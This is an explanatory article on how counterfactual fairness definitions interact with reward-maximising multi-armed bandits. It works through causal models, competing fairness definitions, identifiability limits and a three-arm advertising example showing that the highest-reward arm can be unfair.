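# Fairness versus reward maximisation: why the best option can be unfair under a counterfactual test

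## Background: arms, rewards and counterfactual questions

Under counterfactual fairness, a decision about a person is fair if they would have fared the same had their sex, race or some other sensitive attribute been different. Reward maximisation is the usual aim of systems that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, such as the software that ranks adverts on a website. These systems try the options, measure what each brings in, and settle on the one that brings in most. This aim can conflict with counterfactual fairness, because an advert-ranking rule may earn more than any other and still do much better with a man than it would have done had the same person been a woman. Stating the conflict exactly requires terms from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with repeated choice under uncertainty, and the theory of causal models, which gives a meaning to the phrase "had this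 person's sex been different".

### Repeated choice under uncertainty

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the decision-maker chooses one arm and receives a numerical reward, where higher is better. The rewards of arm i follow a fixed but unknown probability distribution with mean μ_i, and the best arm is the one with the highest mean. For a news site, the arms might be headlines, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. For a doctor, the arms are treatments, and the reward is how well the patient does. An arm can also be a whole algorithm. *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (Gao and Feng, 2021) gives the example of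 an online advertising market where each arm is an algorithm for predicting which adverts a user will click, and the reward is the resulting revenue.

The problem is difficult because the decision-maker sees only the reward of the chosen arm. A doctor who prescribes one drug does not see what another drug would have done for that patient. Each choice therefore earns a reward now and produces information for later. The decision-maker can exploit, by choosing the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, by trying an arm that looks worse in case the evidence is misleading.

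*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses two arms to show why pure exploitation fails. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so it is the best arm, with a mean of 0.75. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always takes the one with the higher average. One time in four, the first try of arm 2 gives 0. Arm 2's average is then 0 and arm 1's is 0.5, so the learner never tries arm 2 again.

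The standard measure of such a loss is regret: the expected reward of playing the best arm in every round, minus the mean rewards of the arms that the learner actually chose. With μ* for the mean of the best arm and a_t for the choice in round t,

R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

Over ten rounds with these two arms, three ways of choosing compare as follows.

| Choices | Plays of arm 1 | Plays of arm 2 | Expected reward | Regret |
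|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 every time | 0 | 10 | 7.50 | 0 |
| Each arm three times, then arm 2 | 3 | 7 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| Each arm once, then arm 1 for good | 9 | 1 | 5.25 | 2.25 |

Regret uses the arms' mean rewards rather than the rewards received, so a run of luck neither raises nor lowers it. How regret grows matters more than its size after ten rounds. The learner stuck on arm 1 loses another 0.25 in every further round, while the learner who has settled on arm 2 loses nothing more. The benchmark here is the best arm with fairness ignored, and a learner who may choose only fair arms needs a different benchmark. Trying each arm three times does not guarantee finding the better one. About 16% of the time, arm 2 gives a reward at most once in three tries, and a learner who trusted the averages would then settle on arm 1.

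How far to trust an average is a question for confidence intervals. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses the radius

r = √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm. The chance that any arm's true mean ever lies further than r from its observed average is at most 2/T², or two in a million for 1,000 rounds. The upper-confidence-bound rule adds r to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest total, which is the arm whose mean could plausibly be highest. Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

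Suppose T is 1,000, and the learner has tried one advert rule 400 times with an average of 0.60 and a second 100 times with an average of 0.50. Adding the radii of 0.19 and 0.37 to these averages gives totals of 0.79 and 0.87, so the learner picks the second rule despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.50, the radius shrinks enough after about 70 more tries that the learner returns to the first rule. An arm can have a high total because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins notes that either is a good reason to choose it. Foster and Rakhlin prove that regret under this selection method grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

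So far we have treated everyone who arrives as alike, but the decision-maker usually knows something about the person before choosing, such as their age, location, medical history or past searches. In bandit theory, this information is the context, and a policy is a rule that turns contexts into choices. Suppose half of a site's visitors are students. Arm A gets a click from 80% of students and 20% of everyone else, while arm B gets a click from 40% of students and 50% of everyone else. Always using A gets an average of 0.50 clicks per visitor and always using B gets 0.45, but a policy that shows A to students and B to the rest gets 0.65. A policy may also choose at random. Its expected reward for a person is then the average of the arms' expected rewards, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each arm.

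The context may include a sensitive attribute S, such as sex or race, with values s and s', or other features that reflect it, such as what a person searches for. Click records can show how much reward each arm earns from men and from women, but working out what an arm would have earned from a particular woman had she been a man also requires a causal model.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, a structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) separates the variables that the equations produce from the background variables, or noise, which stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a person's tastes, their luck or the weather. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and its own noise. The causal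 graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Suppose a website uses a single advert-ranking rule. S influences Q, the number of searches a visitor makes, and Q influences R, the number of adverts the visitor clicks. The graph is S → Q → R, and Q is a mediator, a variable through which S affects the reward. If the ranking rule used S directly, the graph would also have an arrow from S to R.

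A causal model can answer three kinds of question, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining. In their medical example, the three answers differ widely. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors give a drug mostly to patients with that symptom. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

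Seeing means reading the records. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent. Doing means asking what would happen if someone imposed the treatment. If a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The drug is harmful on average, and looks good in the records only because mostly resistant people take it. Imagining means asking what would have happened to patients whose fate is already known if they had been treated differently. Of those who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

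Setting a variable X to a constant x is written do(X = x). It means replacing the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This is called a hard intervention. A randomised trial carries one out physically by taking the choice of treatment away from doctors and patients. But no trial can go back and give the patients who died a different treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the question "What if they had a different gender?" is also impossible to answer by experiment.

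Gao and Feng assume that nothing else in the model causes the sensitive attribute S, since outside factors do not usually determine a person's sex or race. Observing S and setting S therefore give the same averages. A question about a particular person still has a different answer, because that answer also depends on what is known about the person.

### A counterfactual in three steps

The website model is small enough to work by hand. Let the equations be

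- Q = 4 + U_Q if S = s, and Q = 2 + U_Q if S = s';
- R = Q × U_R.

The noise U_Q is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The noise U_R is the visitor's clicks per search; it averages 1 and is independent of U_Q. So visitors with S = s click 4 times on average, and visitors with S = s' click twice. A visitor with S = s makes 5 searches and clicks 10 times. How many times would this visitor have clicked with S = s' under the same ranking rule?

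1. Infer the noise from what happened (the technical name is abduction). Since 5 = 4 + U_Q, U_Q is 1. Since 10 = 5 × U_R, U_R is 2. This is someone who searches more than most and clicks twice as often per search.
2. Change S to s' by a hard intervention, keeping both noise values (action).
3. Recompute everything downstream (prediction). Q becomes 2 + 1 = 3, and R becomes 3 × 2 = 6.

The visitor would have clicked 6 times instead of 10. That difference of 4 is twice the average difference between the groups, because this visitor clicks at twice the average rate. Matching people on searches would miss the effect entirely, because searches are the mediator through which S acts. Visitors who make three searches click three times on average in either group.

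All three steps are necessary. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that inferring the noise without making the change answers only a question about seeing, and making the change without inferring the noise answers only a question about doing.

The noise can rarely be worked out as exactly as it is here. In the drug example, an untreated patient who died may have been resistant and unlucky, or not resistant at all. Under the model, the first possibility has a probability of about 2%, which is the 2% given above. A counterfactual is therefore generally a probability distribution over outcomes, and a gap in expected reward averages over that distribution.

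A more awkward problem is that the answer depends on how the model represents the noise, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses. Suppose each visitor had two unrelated click rates, one under S = s and one under S = s', both averaging 1. Every record and every experiment would look the same as before. But the visitor's ten clicks would now carry no information about the click rate under s', and the expected answer would be 3 clicks instead of 6. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general theorem that data from observation and experiments are almost never enough to determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Answering them therefore requires further assumptions, which can matter a good deal for fairness questions.

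Counterfactual questions also differ in what they hold fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a standard reading in which the actual and imagined worlds share their background conditions and differ because one of the causal laws is overridden. The backtracking reading keeps the laws and explains the difference by a change in background conditions. The standard reading seems the natural one for fairness, since the question concerns the same person with only S and its effects changed.

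Bandit theory also uses the word "counterfactual", but in a different sense. Foster and Rakhlin apply it to the effects of treatments that the doctor did not give a patient, whereas the fairness question keeps the arm fixed and changes the patient's S. A learner can estimate the average effect of an untried treatment by giving it to later patients. No choice of arm changes anyone's S, so the fairness question depends on the causal model as well as the data.

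### Choosing a policy as an intervention

The two sets of ideas can be combined by making the arm a variable in the causal graph. Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, draw arrows from the user's features to the arm, because a policy takes those features into account. They also draw arrows from both the features and the arm to the reward, partly through intermediate variables such as the user's feedback on an item. A hard intervention on the arm would mean showing everyone the same thing. Adopting a policy is a soft intervention, which replaces the equation for the arm with one that may still depend on the user's features and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The new equation could be "rule A for students, rule B for everyone else" or "toss a coin".

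Gao and Feng treat their click-prediction algorithms the same way. Each algorithm corresponds to a different probability distribution for one variable given its direct causes, so choosing an arm means choosing which distribution to use. The fairness test combines two interventions on the same model, a soft one on the arm and a hard one on S.

Each arm i has an expected reward μ_i and a counterfactual gap g_i. The gap is the absolute difference in expected reward, under that arm, between a person as they are and the same person with the other value of S. Some definitions measure this gap for one individual, and others average it over a group. The decision-maker wants to maximise μ_i subject to g_i ≤ τ, where the fairness threshold τ is the largest gap that still counts as fair. The same problem can be stated for policies instead of single arms. The decision-maker typically starts without knowing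 μ_i or g_i for any arm, and has to learn both while making choices that affect people.

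## What counterfactual fairness requires

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept for algorithms that make predictions about people, such as how well an applicant will do at law school. Bandit researchers later adapted the definition from predictions to rewards in several ways, and an arm that is fair under one version may be unfair under another.

### The original definition

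Write Ŷ for the prediction and X for the person's features other than S. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and S = s, and for every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s'} = y | X = x, S = s).

The subscript S←s' denotes a hard intervention that sets S to s'. Both sides use the same evidence, x and s, because both concern the person as they really are. As in the website example, we use the evidence only to infer the noise, and when S changes, the variables it influences change too.

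Any prediction based only on things S does not influence, including the noise, is therefore fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = S + U, where U is aggressiveness and S is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others. A driver with S = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3. A premium of 100·X costs this driver 300, but would have cost 200 had S been 0. A premium of 100·(X − S) costs 200 in either case. The first premium ignores the driver's race but is unfair because race affects X. The second is fair because it uses race to remove that effect.

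Kusner and colleagues found the same pattern in survey data on 21,790 American law students. They fitted a causal model in which a student's race, sex and unobserved knowledge all affect college grades, entrance test scores and first-year law grades. They then used the model to generate data for students with their actual race and sex and with altered ones. Changing race shifted the output of a predictor that used every feature and, to a lesser extent, the output of one that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had a very weak effect on grades and test scores in the fitted model. A different causal model could give different results.

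### Versions for repeated choice

In a bandit, the quantity that should stay the same is the reward. Huang and colleagues take a visitor with features x, including S, and compare the expected reward of policy π with S set to each value:

Δ_π = E[R(π, s) | x] − E[R(π, s') | x].

The policy is fair to this visitor if |Δ_π| is at most τ. The test applies to each visitor separately, so an arm can be fair to one visitor and unfair to another. As in the original definition, x is evidence about the visitor, and features that S influences may change when S does.

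Requiring equal average rewards is weaker than requiring equal distributions of rewards. Suppose a treatment is certain to halve a man's pain, but had he been a woman, it would have removed all of the pain or none of it, with equal probability. The expected relief is the same in both cases, but the treatment fails the standard that Kusner and colleagues set for predictions, which requires equal distributions. The difference matters less for clicks, because when the reward is 0 or 1, the average determines the whole distribution.

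Gao and Feng define the gap for a group instead of an individual. They condition only on S, which gives

g_i = |E[R_{S←s'} | S = s] − E[R_{S←s} | S = s]|

under arm i, and they require the gap to stay below the threshold starting from either group. They describe this as varying the sensitive attribute "while fixing other attributes". Their formula does not fix them, however. Changing S also changes whatever S influences, such as what the user searches for.

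Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, do hold the other features fixed. Their main example is an employer who considers job applicants one after another. The gap is the difference in expected reward when only an applicant's S is changed. They compute the expected reward from a score using the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability and flattens out at very low and very high scores. The gap therefore varies between applicants even if S always moves the score by the same amount. Adding 0.5 to a score of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, but adding it to a score of 3 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.97. With τ = 0.1, the same decision is unfair to the applicant who scores 0 and fair to the one who scores 3.

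All of these definitions compare a person with their own counterfactual, unlike merit-based fairness, which forbids preferring a worse arm to a better one.

### What stays fixed when S changes

Whether to hold the other features fixed can decide the verdict. Suppose an arm is a rule for ranking job adverts, and its expected reward is

0.4 + 0.1·S + 0.3·M,

where M is 1 if the visitor has a record of full-time work and 0 if not. Everyone with S = 1 has M = 1. For people with S = 0, M equals a noise variable U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

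A visitor with S = 0 and M = 0 has an expected reward of 0.4. Changing S to 1 and leaving M at 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 0.1. But with S = 1 this visitor would have had a record of full-time work, so recomputing M raises the expected reward to 0.8 and the gap to 0.4. If τ is 0.2, the arm is fair to this visitor when M is held fixed but unfair when M is recomputed.

| Visitor | Expected reward | Gap with M held fixed | Gap with M recomputed |
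|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, M = 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| S = 0, M = 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S = 1, M = 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The 0.25 in the last row is an average. People with S = 1 have M = 1 whatever their U, so their records give no information about what M would have been with S = 0. It could have been 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected reward is 0.55.

The group-level gap is also 0.25, the average of a 0.4 gap for half of the visitors with S = 0 and a 0.1 gap for the other half. With τ = 0.3, the arm would pass Gao and Feng's test even though some visitors have a gap of 0.4.

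Holding features fixed can make the test stricter than recomputing them. If the expected reward were 0.4 + 0.3·S − 0.3·M, the visitor with S = 0 and M = 0 would have a gap of 0.3 with M held fixed, but no gap with M recomputed, because the effects of changing S and M would cancel.

Holding a feature fixed for one person is different from comparing two people who share that feature. Two drivers who both have X = 3 can pay different premiums to the insurer that charges 100·(X − S). One has S = 1 and U = 2, and pays 200. The other has S = 0 and U = 3, and pays 300. The premium is counterfactually fair to both, yet drivers with the same taste in cars pay different amounts depending on their race, because they differ in aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues warn that among people who share the same features, S will generally appear to affect a counterfactually fair prediction.

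Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no hidden variable in their causal graph influences both the features and the reward, so people with the same features are comparable. The insurance example violates this assumption because aggressiveness affects both the choice of car and the number of accidents.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The gap of 0.4 in the job-advert example combines a direct effect of S on the reward, which is 0.1, and an indirect effect through the visitor's work record, which is 0.3. Groups can also differ for reasons that S does not cause. Suppose S is religion, and the region where someone grew up influences both their religion and how many adverts they click. Average clicks will then differ between religions even if a person's religion has no effect on what they click. This difference is called a spurious effect, and it does not contribute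 to the counterfactual gap because changing a person's religion in the model does not change where they grew up.

Path-specific fairness limits some of these effects but not others. Chen, Tian and Quinn, in *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, use direct, indirect and spurious effects as separate measures of fairness for a learner that chooses repeatedly. This gives a decision-maker more control, but the separate effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.4·S·M. For a visitor with S = 0 and M = 0, changing either S or M alone to 1 leaves the reward unchanged, but changing both adds 0.4. Someone who measured both effects from the visitor's actual situation would find no unfairness, while measuring the indirect effect with S already set to 1 would reveal the 0.4. So anyone who sets separate limits has to state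 the values of S and M from which each effect is measured.

A causal model can show which paths exist, but someone has to judge which of them are objectionable. Kusner and colleagues describe a lender that wants to know who will default. Some employers are prejudiced and hire qualified applicants only if they belong to a favoured group. People without jobs default more often, so group membership affects default through employment. Given the same causal model, one could argue that the lender did nothing wrong and may base its decisions on the actual risk of default, or that it would be penalising people a second time for an employer's prejudice.

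*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) argues that such value judgements are inputs to the method and that no automated procedure should make them. The same applies to the list of sensitive attributes. If ignoring the effect of region in the religion example seems wrong, region should be added to the list. Kusner and colleagues similarly suggest that if a person's race is on the list, their mother's race should be too. Silva, a co-author of the 2017 paper, adds that the definition never required this. In practice, responsibility for these decisions falls to lawmakers and regulators where the law covers the case, and otherwise to the organisation that runs the system. An engineer who picks one of the formulas above has also made the decision, perhaps without noticing.

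### Fair outcomes and fair actions

So far we have held the arm fixed and asked whether the reward would change if S did. We can also ask whether the person would have got the same arm. A policy is fair in its actions if it would have chosen each arm with the same probability had the person's S been different. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Its motivating example is a programme to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers, in which a learning system gave each patient a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a human counsellor each week for twelve weeks. One input was the patient's self-reported pain score. Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so such a system could underestimate their pain and give them fewer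 calls from counsellors, even if ethnicity were removed from the inputs.

Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. Suppose a standard dose of a drug works for 80% of men and 40% of women, while a low dose works for 50% of men and 80% of women, and nothing else about the patient matters. Giving everyone the standard dose is perfectly fair in its actions but leaves a gap of 40 percentage points in outcomes. Giving men the standard dose and women the low dose closes that gap, since each works for 80%, but is unfair in its actions because a man would have received a different dose had he been a woman.

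Whether the second policy has fair outcomes also depends on whether the dose changes when S does. If it does, a man has an 80% chance of success either way and the gap is zero, but if the dose stays the same, his chance falls from 80% to 40%. Huang and colleagues average over the same choice of arms in both terms of their formula, so the policy would have a gap of 0.4 and fail their test. The gap g_i of a single arm also keeps the arm fixed. It measures how fair the outcome is for someone who gets arm i, but not who should get that arm. When the right arm depends on S, as with drug doses, a test that keeps the arm fixed can reject a policy that treats both groups equally well.

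The original definition applies to an algorithm's output, so when that output is the choice of arm, the definition becomes fairness of action. One way to achieve this is to base the choice on a person's actual features and the features they would have had under each other value of S. This set is the same whichever group the person belongs to, so any policy that uses only the set is fair in its actions. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing features and train their policy on the completed sets.

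The procedure can greatly change who gets chosen. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) gives the example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the hours they can study. It raises the worry that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional candidate as an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers with two applicants who have the same score. Suppose both scored 70, but the applicant with the disability would have scored 85 without it, and the other would have scored 50 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's two scores gives 77.5 to the applicant with the disability and 60 to the other. This answer works if the model's counterfactual scores are right. If the model wrongly assumed that the disability made little difference, the exceptional candidate would look average.

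### Group averages and demographic parity

Demographic parity is much simpler and requires no causal model. It holds if the predictions, or in a bandit the rewards, have the same distribution in each group. Counterfactual fairness for a group is closely related to it. Suppose that nothing in the model causes S and that the noise behind S is independent of all other noise. Fix an arm, and consider the rewards that people with S = s would have received if S had been s'.

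1. Once S is set to s', the reward depends only on the other noise. That noise is independent of S, so knowing that these people really had S = s makes no difference to the average: E[R_{S←s'} | S = s] = E[R_{S←s'}].
2. For the same reason, E[R_{S←s'}] = E[R_{S←s'} | S = s'].
3. Setting S to s' changes nothing for people who already have s', so E[R_{S←s'} | S = s'] = E[R | S = s'].

The group-level gap is therefore

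g_i = |E[R | S = s'] − E[R | S = s]|,

which is the plain difference between the two groups' average rewards under arm i. In the job-advert example, those averages are 0.80 and 0.55, and the difference is the 0.25 found earlier by counterfactual reasoning.

Gao and Feng assume that nothing causes the sensitive attribute S. Given this and independent noise, their fairness constraint is a limit on the difference in average reward between groups. The difference has the same size whichever group we start from, so one of their two conditions is redundant. Their causal model is still useful because it lets data from one arm or group help estimate the averages for another, but the difference can be measured by giving the arm to a random sample of each group.

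The independence assumption can fail even for sex and race, because of how people enter the data. Suppose only people with a record of full-time work sign up to the job site. The visitors with S = 0 then all have U = 1 and an expected reward of 0.7, which is 0.1 below the 0.8 for visitors with S = 1. But the visitors with S = 1 would still have averaged 0.55 with S = 0, so their counterfactual gap is still 0.25. Although nothing causes S in this example, selection has made S and the noise dependent among the people who remain.

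Where the assumption holds, the gap between the group averages is the average of the individual gaps, some of which may be positive and others negative. If nobody's gap exceeds τ, the gap between groups cannot exceed τ either, so a larger group gap proves that the arm is unfair to somebody. A small group gap does not show that the arm is fair to individuals, because their gaps can cancel out. For example, if an arm favours half of the women by 0.3 and disfavours the other half by 0.3, compared with what they would have got as men, the group gap is zero. Kusner and colleagues reject purely average criteria for this reason.

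This helps with a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove two theorems about predictors in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. One is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, provided that the latent variables are independent of S. The proof averages over individuals, much like the argument above. Silva agrees that the result holds for the basic definition, without path-specific exceptions, when the predictor uses no other inputs associated with S.

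The disagreement is over the reverse claim, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified into a counterfactually fair one. The proof treats the predictor's output as the person's latent variable and defines a new predictor that returns that variable. Since the output has the same distribution in both groups, the supposed latent variable is independent of group membership, S. Changing S leaves latent variables unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in this model.

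Silva objects that calling something a latent variable does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a test score that follows a bell curve in each group. The predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score lies above their group's average, so it satisfies demographic parity. Someone in group s who scores two standard deviations above the group's average gets a prediction of 2. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores under the two values of S, the same person's expected prediction in group s' is 2ρ. With ρ = 1 the prediction is still 2, and the predictor is fair. With ρ = 0.5 the prediction is 1 on average, and with ρ = 0 it is 0 on average. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so no data can reveal ρ.

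An even cruder predictor shows this without any doubt about ρ. It ranks the men from best to worst and the women from worst to best, and uses the rank as the prediction. Both groups get the same distribution of ranks, so demographic parity holds. But the best woman gets the lowest rank, and she would have got the highest as a man if people would keep their place in the ability order when their sex is changed.

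Silva is mathematically right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the implication can fail when someone specifies both the predictor and the causal model, but say that they consider a setting where they may build a model of their choice. Counterfactual fairness is normally a claim about the true causal model, as Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic state explicitly, and it loses its meaning if the model can be chosen freely. If a company may choose the causal model used to assess it, it can pass with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. An auditor therefore needs independent reasons to believe the model, as well as a proof that the predictor is fair within it.

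### What the data can settle

Computing the individual gap requires more than computing group averages, and how much more depends on whether S influences the person's other features. If S influences none of them, Huang and colleagues can compute the gap from data and the causal graph. Changing S then leaves the other features unchanged, so the counterfactual reward is the average reward of people with the other value of S and the same remaining features.

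Chen and colleagues can use the same comparison when S influences other features, because they hold those features fixed and assume that there are no hidden common causes. But the comparison can't be made from data if the comparison group is empty. In the job-advert example, nobody has S = 1 and M = 0, so the gap of 0.1 for the visitor with S = 0 and M = 0 comes entirely from the reward formula and can't be checked against real visitors. In such cases, Chen and colleagues' logistic model extrapolates from other visitors.

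When S influences some features and these have to change with it, the gap may not be computable at all. Huang and colleagues then derive bounds. Whatever value a feature would have taken, it must be one of its possible values. So they try every combination of values for the features that S influences, and take the lowest and highest expected rewards. In symbols, their Theorem 2 gives

Σ_z min_b E[R | s', b, rest] · P(z) ≤ E[R(a, s') | x] ≤ Σ_z max_b E[R | s', b, rest] · P(z).

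Here b runs over the values of the features that S influences, and "rest" is everything else relevant to the reward. The sum is over z, the intermediate variables between the arm and the reward, such as how well an advert fits the user. P(z) is the probability of z given the arm and the person's features.

Suppose we know the reward formula in the job-advert example but not how S affects M. The visitor with S = 0 and M = 0 has an expected reward of 0.4. With S = 1, it would be 0.5 if M stayed at 0 and 0.8 if M became 1, so the gap is between 0.1 and 0.4. The arm is certainly fair if τ is 0.4 or more and certainly unfair if τ is below 0.1. If τ is 0.2, the arm could be fair or unfair, and a cautious decision-maker would have to treat it as unfair. When S influences many features, the bounds may well be too wide to be useful.

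Researchers can calculate a single number instead of bounds if they make stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that each feature depends on a single noise variable and always increases with it. A person then stays at the same percentile when S changes. If a woman makes more searches than 90% of comparable women, she would have made more searches than 90% of comparable men had she been a man, and researchers can use the men's records to find how many searches that is. In Silva's example, this means assuming that ρ is 1. The assumption may be reasonable in some cases, but researchers cannot test it with the data they use to estimate the percentiles.

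Kusner and colleagues are frank about this. They set out three levels of assumption:

- use only observed features that S does not influence, of which there may be few or none;
- add latent variables, such as a student's knowledge, on the basis of expertise in the field;
- specify the equations fully, so that the noise can be computed from the records.

Each successive level lets the predictor use more information about the person but requires more assumptions that nobody can test. "Counterfactual Fairness" describes these assumptions as conjectures, to be revised if new evidence contradicts them.

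A learner may be unable to identify the best fair arm even with unlimited data. In *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, Huh, Bae and Lee (2026) construct two environments with the same two arms. Each arm's rewards have the same distribution in both environments, but one arm's counterfactual reward differs, so the best fair arm differs too. Any data a learner could collect is equally likely in both environments, so a learner that favours the right arm in one must favour the wrong arm in the other. To rule out such cases, Huh and colleagues assume that rewards and counterfactual rewards depend on the same unknown parameters, and that trying all the arms gives data varied enough to estimate all of those parameters.

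### Whether the question makes sense

Counterfactual fairness assumes that "the same person with another race or sex" means something definite, which several critics doubt. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. If a particular black woman had been white, would she have had the same parents, grown up on the same street and gone to the same school? Each answer gives a different person to compare her with, and possibly a different gap between the two.

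A deeper version of the objection concerns what race and sex are. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that social categories are partly made up of the social facts that causal models treat as their effects. A model with an arrow from race to neighbourhood assumes that the two are separate, so that one could change the first and see how the second responds. But if being black in a segregated country partly consists in where one can live and how others treat one, there is no separate thing to change. It is unclear what would remain of race without those facts, or what "changing only race" could mean if they are part of it.

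*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper by proponents of the approach, defends it on the grounds that structural equations give the question an operational meaning, since one can change the value of S in the equations and recompute. This gives the question a definite answer within a model but does not show that the model describes anything real, which is what the critics dispute.

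Kusner and colleagues give a better reply, which treats an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of specific interventions. Each may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, researchers can randomly change the name on a job application and see whether employers respond differently. This changes how employers perceive the applicant's race, which is one aspect of race. Silva similarly argues that even if race has many aspects and no single intervention controls them all, it does not follow that race is not a meaningful cause of anything.

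The reply works best when it specifies which aspect is being changed. An engineer can run a ranking rule twice on the same profile, changing only the recorded sex, and see whether the adverts differ. This doesn't seem to require a theory of what sex is. But changing only one aspect limits what the test can show. Swapping the name on an application can reveal an employer's prejudice, but not how the applicant's race affected their grades. To include that effect, one has to say which parts of the applicant's life would have gone differently, and the critics' objection to doing so keeps most of its force. In the job-advert example, the objection applies much more strongly to the gap of 0.4, which depends on a whole alternative working life, than to the gap of 0.1.

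## Why the highest-reward arm can be unfair

Whichever version of the counterfactual gap a decision-maker adopts, the best arm can exceed the threshold. The argument has three premises:

1. An arm's expected reward is an average over everyone who arrives. The same average can come from equal rewards for both values of S or from very unequal ones.
2. S affects the reward more under some arms than under others.
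3. The fairness test excludes any arm under which S changes the expected reward by more than τ.

The test may therefore exclude the arm with the highest average reward. The claim is only that this can happen, so one example proves it. How often it happens depends mostly on the second premise, which is a factual claim about the arms.

Gao and Feng use the example of an online advertising market. One click-prediction algorithm might earn more overall than its rivals while bringing in a lot of revenue from male customers and little from female customers. They write that "the best intervention is not always fair", because it may favour a majority group. They contrast this with merit-based fairness, which a decision-maker who always picks the best arm cannot violate. Merit-based fairness protects the arms themselves, such as job applicants, while counterfactual fairness protects the people who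 receive the arm. The arm that is best on average may be poor for some of those people.

### An example with three arms

Gao and Feng give no figures for their example, so the figures here are invented. A website has equal numbers of male visitors (S = s) and female visitors (S = s') and chooses among three advert-ranking rules. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose the site can know nothing about a visitor except S, and S is independent of the noise. The counterfactual gap is then the difference between the two groups' click rates.

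| Arm | Men | Women | Average | Gap | Fair if τ = 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | No |
| B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.06 | Yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |

Arm A has the highest expected reward but fails the fairness test. Among the arms that pass, B has the highest expected reward. Its average is 0.07 clicks per visitor lower than A's, or 70 clicks per thousand visitors, and this difference is the price of fairness. Arm C treats the groups exactly alike, but B already passes with τ = 0.10, so the site has no reason to give up a further 0.08 clicks per visitor by choosing C.

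A learner that uses the upper-confidence-bound rule would settle on A because it tracks only each arm's average reward. It would not favour a fourth arm that earned 0.70 from both men and women over A. In the 2021 experiments of Huang and colleagues, standard learners broke the fairness threshold in a substantial share of their recommendations. However, a high reward does not prove that an arm is unfair, because in the paired environments of Huh and colleagues, an arm's rewards look the same whether or not it is fair.

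Knowing more about each visitor does not remove the problem. A policy that uses a visitor's age and past searches averages over fewer people and picks the arm with the highest expected reward for visitors of that kind. The choice still does not take into account what the same visitor would have received with the other value of S.

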